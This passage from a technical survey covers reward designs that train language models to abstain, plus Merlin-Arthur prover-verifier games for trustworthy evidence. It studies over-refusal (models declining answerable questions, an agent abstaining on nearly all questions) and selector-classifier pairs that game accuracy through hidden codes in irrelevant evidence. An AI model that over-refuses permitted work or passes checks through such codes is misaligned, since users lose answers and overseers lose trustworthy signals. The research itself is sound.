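Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect, which Che and colleagues analyse. Suppose seven of the eight responses abstain and earn 0, while one answers and earns $r$. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the lone answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1} \approx \pm 2.65.$$

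The size of $r$ cancels out. A wrong answer gets the same negative advantage whether the penalty is 3 or 1, and a right answer gets a positive advantage of equal size. On average, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, even though the developer chose a penalty of 3 to set that threshold at 75%. This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem. The lone answer's advantage is then 0.875 if right and −2.625 if wrong, which preserves the three-to-one ratio.

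### Rewarding a judgement about the evidence

GRACE, whose training contexts the previous section described, rewards the model for judging whether the evidence is sufficient before it considers the answer. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient and fall back on memory. Zhao and colleagues score the response in stages:

$$R = \begin{cases}0 & \text{wrong format,}\\ 0.5 & \text{right format, wrong judgement of the evidence,}\\ 1.5 & \text{correctly says the evidence is insufficient,}\\ 1.5 + R_c & \text{correctly treats the evidence as sufficient.}\end{cases}$$

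The last term is $R_c = \alpha\, S_{\text{evidence}} + \beta\, S_{\text{answer}}$, where $S_{\text{evidence}}$ and $S_{\text{answer}}$ measure word overlap with the reference evidence and answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. A model that correctly reports insufficient evidence may also guess from memory, but the guess adds no reward even if it is right.

This reward has its own break-even point. Let $q$ be the probability that the context is sufficient, and $c$ the average value of $R_c$ when it is. Quoting evidence and answering earns $0.5 + q(1+c)$ on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient earns $0.5 + (1-q)$. Answering pays more when

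$$q > \frac{1}{2+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% if the expected content reward is zero, and 33% if it is 1 point. GRACE therefore favours answering. It also doesn't penalise wrong answers when the context is sufficient, and these still earn at least 1.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same contexts and with the untrained models, which received three worked examples in the prompt. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model accepted. For insufficient contexts, acceptance means that the response flagged the lack of evidence.

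| Model and training | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient | QASPER, sufficient | QASPER, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 84.1 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 27.4 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 87.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
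| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 88.9 | 44.6 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

For Qwen, GRACE beat supervised training in every column. For Llama on HotpotQA, it detected fewer insufficient contexts than supervised training did. Before training, Llama abstained far too often on HotpotQA. Both methods made it answer more, but they also left it missing about half of the insufficient contexts.

Rewards that cover only answering or only abstaining do worse. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with ARENA, a method whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence. On HotpotQA, it answered 90.5% of the answerable questions correctly but flagged only 38.7% of the unanswerable ones. TrustAlign, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, flagged 96.6% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly.

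GRACE can fail to correct a model when every response in a group earns the same reward. DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, normally discards such groups and samples new ones. Zhao and colleagues dropped this step because they expected the overlap scores to keep rewards varied, but they compute those scores only on sufficient contexts. On an insufficient context, if eight well-formatted responses all quote irrelevant text as evidence, each earns 0.5 and the model gets no signal to correct the error.

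### Missing evidence and missing confidence

GRACE rewards abstention when the context is insufficient, whereas many other methods reward it when the model is likely to be wrong. These conditions often coincide, but they can differ, as in the contract example. Without the deadline clause, a model may answer with high confidence that the letter was in time, because the letter meets the only condition in the file. Conversely, a model may be likely to miscount working days across a public holiday even though the file contains every fact it needs.

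| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Context is sufficient | Both methods favour answering | Evidence labels favour answering, confidence rewards favour abstaining |
| Context is insufficient | Evidence labels favour abstaining, confidence rewards favour answering | Both methods favour abstaining |

The semantic-confidence reward of An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, is a clear example of training on confidence. The model gets a question without any documents and must give an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", which counts as abstaining. It does this ten times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. If response $i$ belongs to a group $C_i$ and states its confidence as $U_i$, the reward is

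$$R_{\text{conf}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |C_i| \ge 5 \text{ and } U_i = \text{"sure"},\\ 1 & \text{if } |C_i| < 5 \text{ and } U_i = \text{"unsure"},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If six of the ten answers agree and the other four are all different, the six earn the point for "sure" and the four earn it for "unsure". The total reward also includes separate rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

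An and Xu trained two models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and measured how well they balanced answering questions they could answer before training with abstaining on the rest. On Pararel, their Llama 3 8B model scored 74.3 out of 100, below the 79.0 of R-Tuning, an older supervised method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. Their model scored higher than R-Tuning on three other question sets, with 70.8 against 49.5 on TriviaQA, 61.3 against 43.5 on Natural Questions, and 62.3 against 39.5 on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Agreement between samples seems to transfer better to new subjects than a fixed division into known and unknown questions.

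Agreement is a poor guide when a context is misleading, though. If all ten responses to the stripped contract are "in time", this reward gives each a point for being sure. They wouldn't earn the correctness reward, but "unsure" wouldn't earn it either, so that reward gives the model no reason to abstain.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also estimate confidence from a group of samples, but use the known correct answers. They start from TruthRL, an earlier GRPO method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the break-even point at 50%. For each question, they calculate the share of attempted answers that are correct, $\hat p = n_c/(n_c+n_w)$, where $n_c$ and $n_w$ count the correct and wrong answers. They then adjust the advantage of every abstention:

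$$A_{\text{abstain}} \leftarrow A_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda(1 - 2\hat p).$$

For example, suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The abstentions start with an advantage of 0.30. Since $\hat p$ is one third, an adjustment with $\lambda = 1$ adds 0.33, bringing their advantage to about 0.63. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, it would be −0.63. Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage instead of the reward because a larger reward for abstaining would raise the group's mean and weaken the signal for the rare correct answers to hard questions. When they changed the reward directly, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL.

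TIAR is presented as a remedy for TruthRL's fixed 50% threshold, but its adjustment does not change that threshold. The adjustment is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, as is the advantage that TruthRL already gives an abstention. TIAR therefore strengthens TruthRL's existing incentive to abstain in the first case and to answer in the second.

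The measured gains are also small. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details, TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run. Both measures collapsed with $\lambda = 0.3$ but not with 0.5 or 1, which suggests that training is unstable and makes a 17-to-14 split hard to interpret.

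The distinction between evidence and confidence also affects what counts as abstaining too often. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues say a model over-refuses if it declines a question it could have answered from memory. One of their examples asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. A model that knows the date may still say "I don't know" if the retriever returns a passage about a bobsleigh event. Abstaining is correct if the model must answer only from the documents, but unhelpful if the user just wants the date.

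Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on English questions and Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese ones. When all ten retrieved passages were irrelevant, the models refused many more of the questions they reliably answered without documents. Refusal training with R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it. In-context fine-tuning put both relevant and irrelevant passages into the training prompts and used a refusal as the target only when neither the passages nor the model's memory supplied the answer. So a model that has learned to refuse what it doesn't know may become too cautious when the retrieved text is irrelevant. Better refusals didn't reliably improve accuracy or confidence calibration.

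### Why abstaining is the easier reward to earn

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to abstain long before it learns to answer correctly. The same short abstention is right for every insufficient context, whereas each question needs a different answer. To answer correctly, the model must find the evidence, read it properly and draw the right conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it example searches. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. By the break-even rule, the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, but it abstained on 99.9% of questions. GRPO's normalisation probably contributed. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining produces the same advantage, +2.65, as a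 reward of 1. Early in training, when an agent can't search well, many groups contain no correct answer, so even a tiny reward reinforces abstaining as strongly as a large one would.

Che and colleagues explain why a model may not recover from such a collapse. Let the model answer with probability $a$, controlled by an internal score $v$ through the logistic function, $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. When the expected reward for answering is $m$, the reward changes with $v$ at the rate

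$$a(1-a)\,m.$$

If answering loses points on average, training lowers $v$. Because the same parameters affect many questions, the model also starts to abstain on questions it can answer. As $a$ approaches zero, so does $a(1-a)$, so rewards from questions worth answering can barely raise $v$ again.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty's pull back towards the starting model is proportional to $a(1-a)(v-v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the starting score, so it fades for the same reason. Meanwhile, the training curve appears to show progress because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero.

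In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse, as the theory allows, but this was tested in only one run. The proofs cover simplified models in which answering loses points on average and many questions share a limited internal signal. Ordinary language models don't meet all the assumptions, so the analysis explains how a collapse can happen but doesn't show that every penalty causes one.

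#### Penalising excess abstentions

Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, pays less for abstaining on questions that the model can probably answer. They first train a version of the agent without abstention and record its success rate $p_q$ on each question $q$. The basic reward for abstaining is then

$$R_{\text{base}}(q) = 1 - \max(p_q, 0.05)^{\gamma},$$

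where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% success rate, the reward is 0.70 with $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.21 with $\gamma = 0.2$. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so the smaller value of $\gamma$ makes it worthwhile to try.

A second term corrects the abstention rate during training. From the success rates, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of abstentions $\mu$ that they expect in a batch, and compare it with the observed share $\hat\mu$:

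$$E = \frac{\hat\mu - \mu}{\mu}, \qquad E_{\max} = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

When the model abstains too often, the method subtracts $\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\left(R_{\text{base}}(q) + 1\right)$ from the reward for abstaining. When the model abstains too rarely, the method raises that reward. For example, if the expected abstention rate is 25% and the observed rate is 50%, then $E = 1$ and $E_{\max} = 3$. For the question above, the penalty is about 0.40, so the reward for abstaining drops from 0.21 to −0.19.

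The drawback of this correction is that a wrong answer, which earns 0, now earns more than an abstention. The correction also works only when a group contains different kinds of response. If all the responses to a question abstain, they get the same lower reward, so their advantages are still zero.

The next table gives averages over three sets of multi-step questions, for agents that had seen example searches before reinforcement learning.

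| Reward for abstaining | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Correct, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the share of given answers that were correct rose by about 10 points compared with no reward for abstaining, while correct answers overall fell by 2.3 points. Much of that rise comes from answering fewer questions. AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.25$ abstained about as often as the fixed reward of 0.2, so comparing those two is fairer. AWA-RL scored roughly two points higher in overall accuracy and 1.5 points higher in the accuracy of given answers. Its larger advantage may be stability, since it didn't collapse even without the initial example searches.

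#### Separate rewards for searching and answering

An abstention can also hide whose mistake it was. If a search agent fails to find the contract's deadline clause, the part of the system that writes the answer is right to abstain, but a reward based only on correct answers penalises both. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, address this with Divide and Cooperate (DAC), which gives a searcher and an answer generator different rewards. Let $s = 1$ if the retrieved evidence is sufficient, $v = 1$ if the generator abstains and $a = 1$ if its answer is correct, with each value 0 otherwise. The rewards are

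$$r_{\text{searcher}} = s(1-v), \qquad r_{\text{generator}} = s\,a + (1-s)\,v.$$

The searcher gets a reward of 1 for finding the ten-day clause even if the generator misreads it and gets 0. If the searcher misses the clause and the generator abstains, the generator gets 1 and the searcher 0. The searcher also gets 0 when the generator abstains despite sufficient evidence, so it learns to favour evidence that the generator can currently use.

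The generator's reward shows why over-abstention is likely. Let $q$ be the probability that the evidence is sufficient and $k$ the probability that the generator answers correctly when it is. Answering earns $qk$ on average and abstaining earns $1-q$, so answering pays only when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A model that never misreads sufficient evidence should answer whenever the evidence is more than 50% likely to be sufficient. If the model misreads sufficient evidence half the time, that threshold rises to 67%. Weaker readers therefore abstain more, which gives them less practice at reading. Under GRACE, the threshold never exceeds 50%, because the model is rewarded for correctly judging that the evidence is sufficient even when its answer is wrong.

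Park and colleagues counter this with "hard positives". They add irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient evidence, which makes the answer harder to find, and abstaining still gets no reward. In the contract example, this would mean keeping the ten-day clause and surrounding it with clauses on payment, packaging and insurance. They show in a simplified mathematical model that a generator trained only on easy sufficient contexts may do best by rejecting all the difficult ones, and that giving hard positives enough weight removes this incentive.

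With Qwen3-8B, DAC got an average of 47.2% of answers exactly right across seven question sets, compared with 45.6% for the best competing methods. Without hard positives, its average fell by 2.6 points, and its score dropped on every set. During training, the generator without hard positives also answered less often when the evidence was sufficient.

The 2.6-point drop doesn't directly measure over-abstention, because Park and colleagues disabled abstention in the main test. Training with distracting documents may simply have made the model better at reading noisy search results. The generator's answer rate during training is more direct evidence that hard positives reduce over-abstention.

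DAC's check for sufficient evidence is also crude. A search can pass if any document contains the words of the correct answer, even in an unrelated sentence. The generator then loses its reward for correctly abstaining, a problem similar to training on the mislabelled contexts described earlier.

### Controlling abstention from outside the model

All these methods build the decision to abstain into the model. The alternative is to have the model always answer, then estimate the probability that the answer is right and withhold it if that probability is below a chosen threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) that this works at least as well once the model has been trained equally well to answer.

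Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches' error rates among given answers when both systems answer the same share of questions. Otherwise, a model could look better just because it answers fewer questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower error rate, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

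Their method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), has two steps:

1. GRPO trains the model to answer, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.
2. A separate estimator scores each answer, and the system withholds those below a threshold. The best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is correct.

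The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. At the same answer rates, TAPS with the probe had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons. TAPS's error rate was also 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, another reinforcement learning method. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5.05 points better. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average.

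To find where TruthRL's gains come from, they also applied semantic entropy, an estimator that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, to the models before any extra training. When it withheld as many answers as TruthRL, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers. Training a model to abstain had apparently made it better at answering, but not much better than an external estimator at choosing when to abstain.

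The external threshold is also easier to control. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which by the break-even rule should move the threshold from 25% to 50% and then 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, it rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased, when by the rule it should have fallen. With TAPS, a developer can change the share of questions answered by moving the threshold, without retraining.

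Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation to fix collapse. Their model always answers and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c = 0.7$, so overstating or understating its confidence lowers the expected reward. The developer can apply the break-even rule to the reported confidence after training. In their tests on language models, this method improved accuracy and calibration and increased the share of questions answered.

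The TAPS tests cover only short factual questions without documents, and Zhang and colleagues leave retrieval to future work. In their setting, the only reason to abstain is that the model's memory may be wrong. With retrieved documents, an estimator would also have to detect that the contract file lacks a deadline, even when the model repeatedly and confidently answers that the notice was in time. A probe might learn this from examples with the evidence removed, but it would need the same carefully built data as abstention training. Joren and colleagues come closer to what such a system requires, because they combine the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question.

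## The game between a helper, an adversary and a verifier

Building contexts before training means deciding in advance which gaps the model will face. Alternatively, two other programs can choose the contexts: a helper that tries to get the model to answer correctly and an adversary that tries to get it to answer wrongly. This idea comes from research on classifiers that see only a selected part of their input. Researchers added the adversary because a classifier and a helper alone could reach high accuracy with worthless evidence.

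*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the failure with pictures of boats and islands. Half the pictures show a boat, half show an island, and all of them contain both sea and sky. A selector sees the whole picture and passes one small patch to a classifier, which must name the class from that patch. Training rewards the pair only for correct answers, so they can settle on a code in which the selector sends sea for every boat and sky for every island. The classifier is then always right because the selector's choice of patch reveals the class, although a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the patches contain what distinguishes a boat from an island.

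The same could happen with the contract. A helper that knows the answer could show the model the payment clause whenever a notice is late and the packaging clause whenever it is on time. The model would learn to give the right answer from irrelevant text.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how much a selector and classifier rely on such a code. Let $H(c \mid z \subseteq x)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about the class $c$ of a random picture $x$ that contains the patch $z$. Let $P_e$ be the classifier's error rate and $|C|$ the number of classes. The information that must have come from the choice of patch is at least

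$$I_{\text{coop}} = \max\left(0,\; H(c \mid z \subseteq x) - \left[H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|C|-1)\right]\right),$$

where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The square brackets contain the most uncertainty that is compatible with the error rate. A patch of sea leaves one bit of uncertainty between boat and island, yet the classifier makes no errors, so the whole bit came from the code.

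This behaviour appeared in practice with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, restricted to the digits 1 to 5. Without an adversary, the error rate stayed low even when the selected pixels carried little information about the digit. With an adversary, $I_{\text{coop}}$ fell to zero, and very small selections caused more errors, as they should.

### Two early repairs

Text classifiers can use similar codes. For example, a selector could pass on only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this problem degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In one of their experiments, a selector trained only to cooperate picked out ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review that said a cloudy beer looked "pretty gross".

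Their remedy is a complement predictor, a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss of the main classifier and $L_{\text{comp}}$ that of the complement predictor, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max\{L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{comp}} + h,\; 0\}.$$

The penalty disappears once the complement predictor does worse than the main classifier by at least $h$. This prevents the sea-and-sky code, because the complement predictor still sees the boat. This requirement also resembles the condition for properly stripping a context. In the four-sentence contract passage, the selector would have to take both sentences that reveal the deadline.

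Wäldchen and colleagues show that a code can still survive, using a counterexample with four film reviews. Here is a version of it:

| Review | Label | Selected words | Words left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |

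The selector uses "The" as a code for "not". The main classifier is always right, and the complement predictor can only guess, because each set of leftover words occurs once with each label. Yet each selection also fits one positive and one negative review, so the selected words alone are no evidence of the label. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim this is likely in practice, but the example rules out a general guarantee.

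*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an adversary that selects evidence for the wrong label. To find evidence that a review is positive, one generator selects words from positive reviews and another selects words from negative ones. A discriminator receives only the selected words and predicts whether they came from a positive review. Both generators are trained to make it predict that they did.

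A code based on punctuation fails here because the adversary can copy it. Suppose the helpful generator selects word $i$ in a share $f_i$ of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share $n_i$ of negative reviews. Chang and colleagues prove that the adversary's best strategy is to select it in a share

$$\min(f_i, n_i)$$

of negative reviews. If commas occur in 95% of both kinds of review, the adversary can select them as often as the helper does. If "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 3% of negative ones, the adversary can't select it in more than 3%. The helper therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common in positive reviews.

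On Amazon book reviews, 68.7% of the words that the helpful generator selected matched the reference evidence, compared with 55.1% for an earlier method without an adversary. On electronics reviews, the figures were 70.0% and 49.7%. But the proof assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another and the generators select them independently. This assumption fails in real text whenever one word changes another's meaning, as in "not good". The proof also assumes ideal players, so it doesn't guarantee the quality of the evidence when the players make mistakes.

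### How Morgana breaks the code

Wäldchen and colleagues address both limitations with an idea from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, as Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, explain, a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. For example, a prover can show that a large number is not prime by naming a factor, which the verifier checks by division. A good protocol needs two properties:

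- Completeness: if the claim is true, the prover can persuade the verifier to accept it with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whatever any prover sends.

In the version for classifiers, the verifier is a classifier called Arthur. A helpful selector, Merlin, chooses a patch to lead Arthur to the correct class. An adversarial selector, Morgana, chooses one to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them sent a patch and may answer "Don't know". Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class when given Merlin's patches. Soundness is how often Arthur answers correctly or abstains when given Morgana's.

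If Arthur and Merlin start with the sea-and-sky code, the game can then develop as follows:

1. Arthur takes sea to mean boat and sky to mean island. Morgana sends the sky from a boat picture, so Arthur answers "island", and sends the sea from an island picture, so Arthur answers "boat". Completeness is 100% and soundness is 0%.
2. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Morgana's patches no longer work, and soundness rises to 100%.
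3. Arthur can't tell who sent a patch, so it gives the same answer when Merlin sends sea or sky. Completeness falls to 0%.
4. Merlin switches to patches that occur in only one class, such as part of a hull or a palm tree. Morgana can't find a hull in a picture of an island, so Arthur can name the class safely. Completeness and soundness are both 100%.

Morgana can also make the code in the film reviews fail. From "The film was good", Morgana can send "The" and "good", which Arthur reads as negative.

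In the contract example, Merlin would keep the ten-day clause, while Morgana would hide it and leave only the clause that requires written notice. If Arthur answers "in time" because the letter was in writing, Morgana wins. Training then pushes Arthur to abstain when it sees only the written-notice clause.

It matters that Arthur judges each patch separately, because a code can survive if the verifier sees what both sides submit, as in AI safety via debate, a related proposal from 2018. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a pair of numbers. The pairs [1, 2], [3, 4] and [5, 6] belong to one class, and [3, 2], [5, 4] and [7, 6] to the other. Almost every number occurs in the same position once in each class, so Arthur usually can't infer the class from a single number alone. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest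 sum that fits everything it has seen. For [3, 4], Merlin reveals the 3, which leaves [3, 2] and [3, 4], and Arthur correctly picks [3, 4]. If Morgana adds the 4, that only confirms the answer. Morgana can't mislead Arthur because it can't hide what Merlin has shown.

### The losses

Arthur gives a probability to each class and to "Don't know". Let $x$ be a picture with correct class $c(x)$, and let $s$ be a mask that leaves $k$ pixels visible. Write $A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)}$ for the probability that Arthur gives the correct class and $A(s\cdot x)_0$ for the probability of "Don't know". The losses on Merlin's and Morgana's masks are

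$$L_M = -\log A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)}, \qquad L_{\widehat M} = -\log\left(A(s\cdot x)_0 + A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)}\right).$$

Suppose Arthur gives the correct class 20%, "Don't know" 70% and the wrong class 10%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 if the mask came from Merlin and 0.11 if it came from Morgana. On Morgana's masks, the loss depends only on the probability Arthur gives to wrong classes, so abstaining has no advantage over answering correctly.

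Merlin tries to make $L_M$ as small as possible, and Morgana tries to make $L_{\widehat M}$ as large as possible. Arthur minimises a weighted sum of the two, averaged over the pictures:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_M + \gamma\,L_{\widehat M}.$$

The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious Arthur should be. Suppose Merlin sends sea from boat pictures and Morgana sends it equally often from island pictures. If Arthur gives "boat" a probability $b$ when it sees sea, the average loss is proportional to

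$$-(1-\gamma)\log b - \gamma\log(1-b),$$

which is lowest at $b = 1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.75$, Arthur gives "boat" only 25%. The other 75% could go to either "island" or "Don't know" without changing this loss. But if Arthur began to answer "island", Morgana could exploit that by sending sea from boat pictures, so "Don't know" is the only safe answer.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the sea patches comes from Merlin, Arthur gives "boat" a probability above 0.5 only when $p > \gamma$. This matches the break-even rule for rewards, with $\gamma$ as the threshold. A weight of $\gamma = 0.75$ therefore makes Arthur as cautious as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer would. Wäldchen and colleagues chose weights above 0.5 because they wanted high soundness.

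### What completeness and soundness guarantee

Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on a test set, but they don't directly show whether Merlin's patches are good evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues define that quality as precision. Take a random picture $y$ and let Merlin select a patch $M(y)$. Then take another random picture $x$ that contains the same patch. The average precision is the probability that both pictures belong to the same class:

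$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{x}\left[c(x)=c(y) \mid M(y)\subseteq x\right]\right].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution the pictures come from. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5 because half the pictures with sea show boats, while part of a hull has a precision of 1.

Their Theorem 2.11 gives a lower bound on precision when there are two classes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M) \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{(1-\epsilon_c)+r\,\epsilon_s/B}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

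The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\epsilon_c$ is the completeness error, the share of pictures for which Merlin fails to lead Arthur to the correct class. The theorem uses the class with the higher share.
- $\epsilon_s$ is the soundness error, the share of pictures for which Morgana leads Arthur to the wrong class, again for the worse class.
- $B$ is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.
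- $\alpha$ is Morgana's relative success rate, which compares its strength with Merlin's.
- $\kappa$ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures whether patches that are spread over many pictures in one class are packed into a few pictures in the other.

Precision also gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's patch provides about the class. On average, learning that a picture contains the patch provides at least $H(c) - H_b(\Pr_{\mathcal D}(M))$ bits, where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the class beforehand.

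In the simplest case, both error rates are 10% and $\kappa = \alpha = B = 1$. The theorem then gives

$$1 - 0.1 - \frac{0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.80.$$

With balanced classes, the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit and $H_b(0.8)$ is about 0.72, so the patch provides at least 0.28 bits. The guarantee depends heavily on the ratio $\kappa/\alpha$, as these values from the formula show:

| Both error rates | $\kappa/\alpha$ | Precision, at least | Information, at least |
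|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 10% | 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 bits |
| 10% | 6 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 1% | 6 | 0.93 | 0.64 bits |

#### A weak adversary

The relative success rate is needed because a low soundness error could simply mean that Morgana is bad at the game. For a class $l$, let $F_l^*$ be the set of all pictures that contain at least one patch with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class $l$. With $\mathcal D_l$ for the pictures of class $l$ and $\mathcal D_{-l}$ for those of the other class,

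$$\alpha = \min_l \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}\left[A(\widehat M(x)) = l \mid x\in F_l^*\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D_l}\left[A(M(x)) = l \mid x\in F_l^*\right]}.$$

The numerator is how often Morgana ($\widehat M$) convinces Arthur that a picture belongs to $l$ when it belongs to the other class but contains a patch that would convince him. The denominator is how often Merlin convinces Arthur when the picture does belong to $l$. If Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the formula doubles the measured soundness error. Morgana therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it can find the patches that Merlin uses.

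Giving both players equally powerful algorithms usually helps, but Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where it isn't enough. Pictures in one class have a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number, and Merlin shows all of them. Each of these pictures has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Morgana can deceive Arthur only by finding a subset that adds up to the right number, a problem with no known efficient solution. Soundness therefore looks excellent even though the pixels Merlin shows carry no information about the class.

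#### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues explain asymmetric feature correlation with 14 pictures of fish and fruit. In one class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the other class, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish.

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This strategy fails only for the two crowded pictures. The picture of six fruits belongs to the first class but contains no fish, so Merlin can't help, and Morgana can send a fruit. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%. Yet each fish occurs in one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it provides no information about the class.

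For a set of patches $F$, let $F^*$ now be all the pictures that contain at least one of them. The formula for $\kappa$ compares how common a patch $z$ is among these pictures in the two classes:

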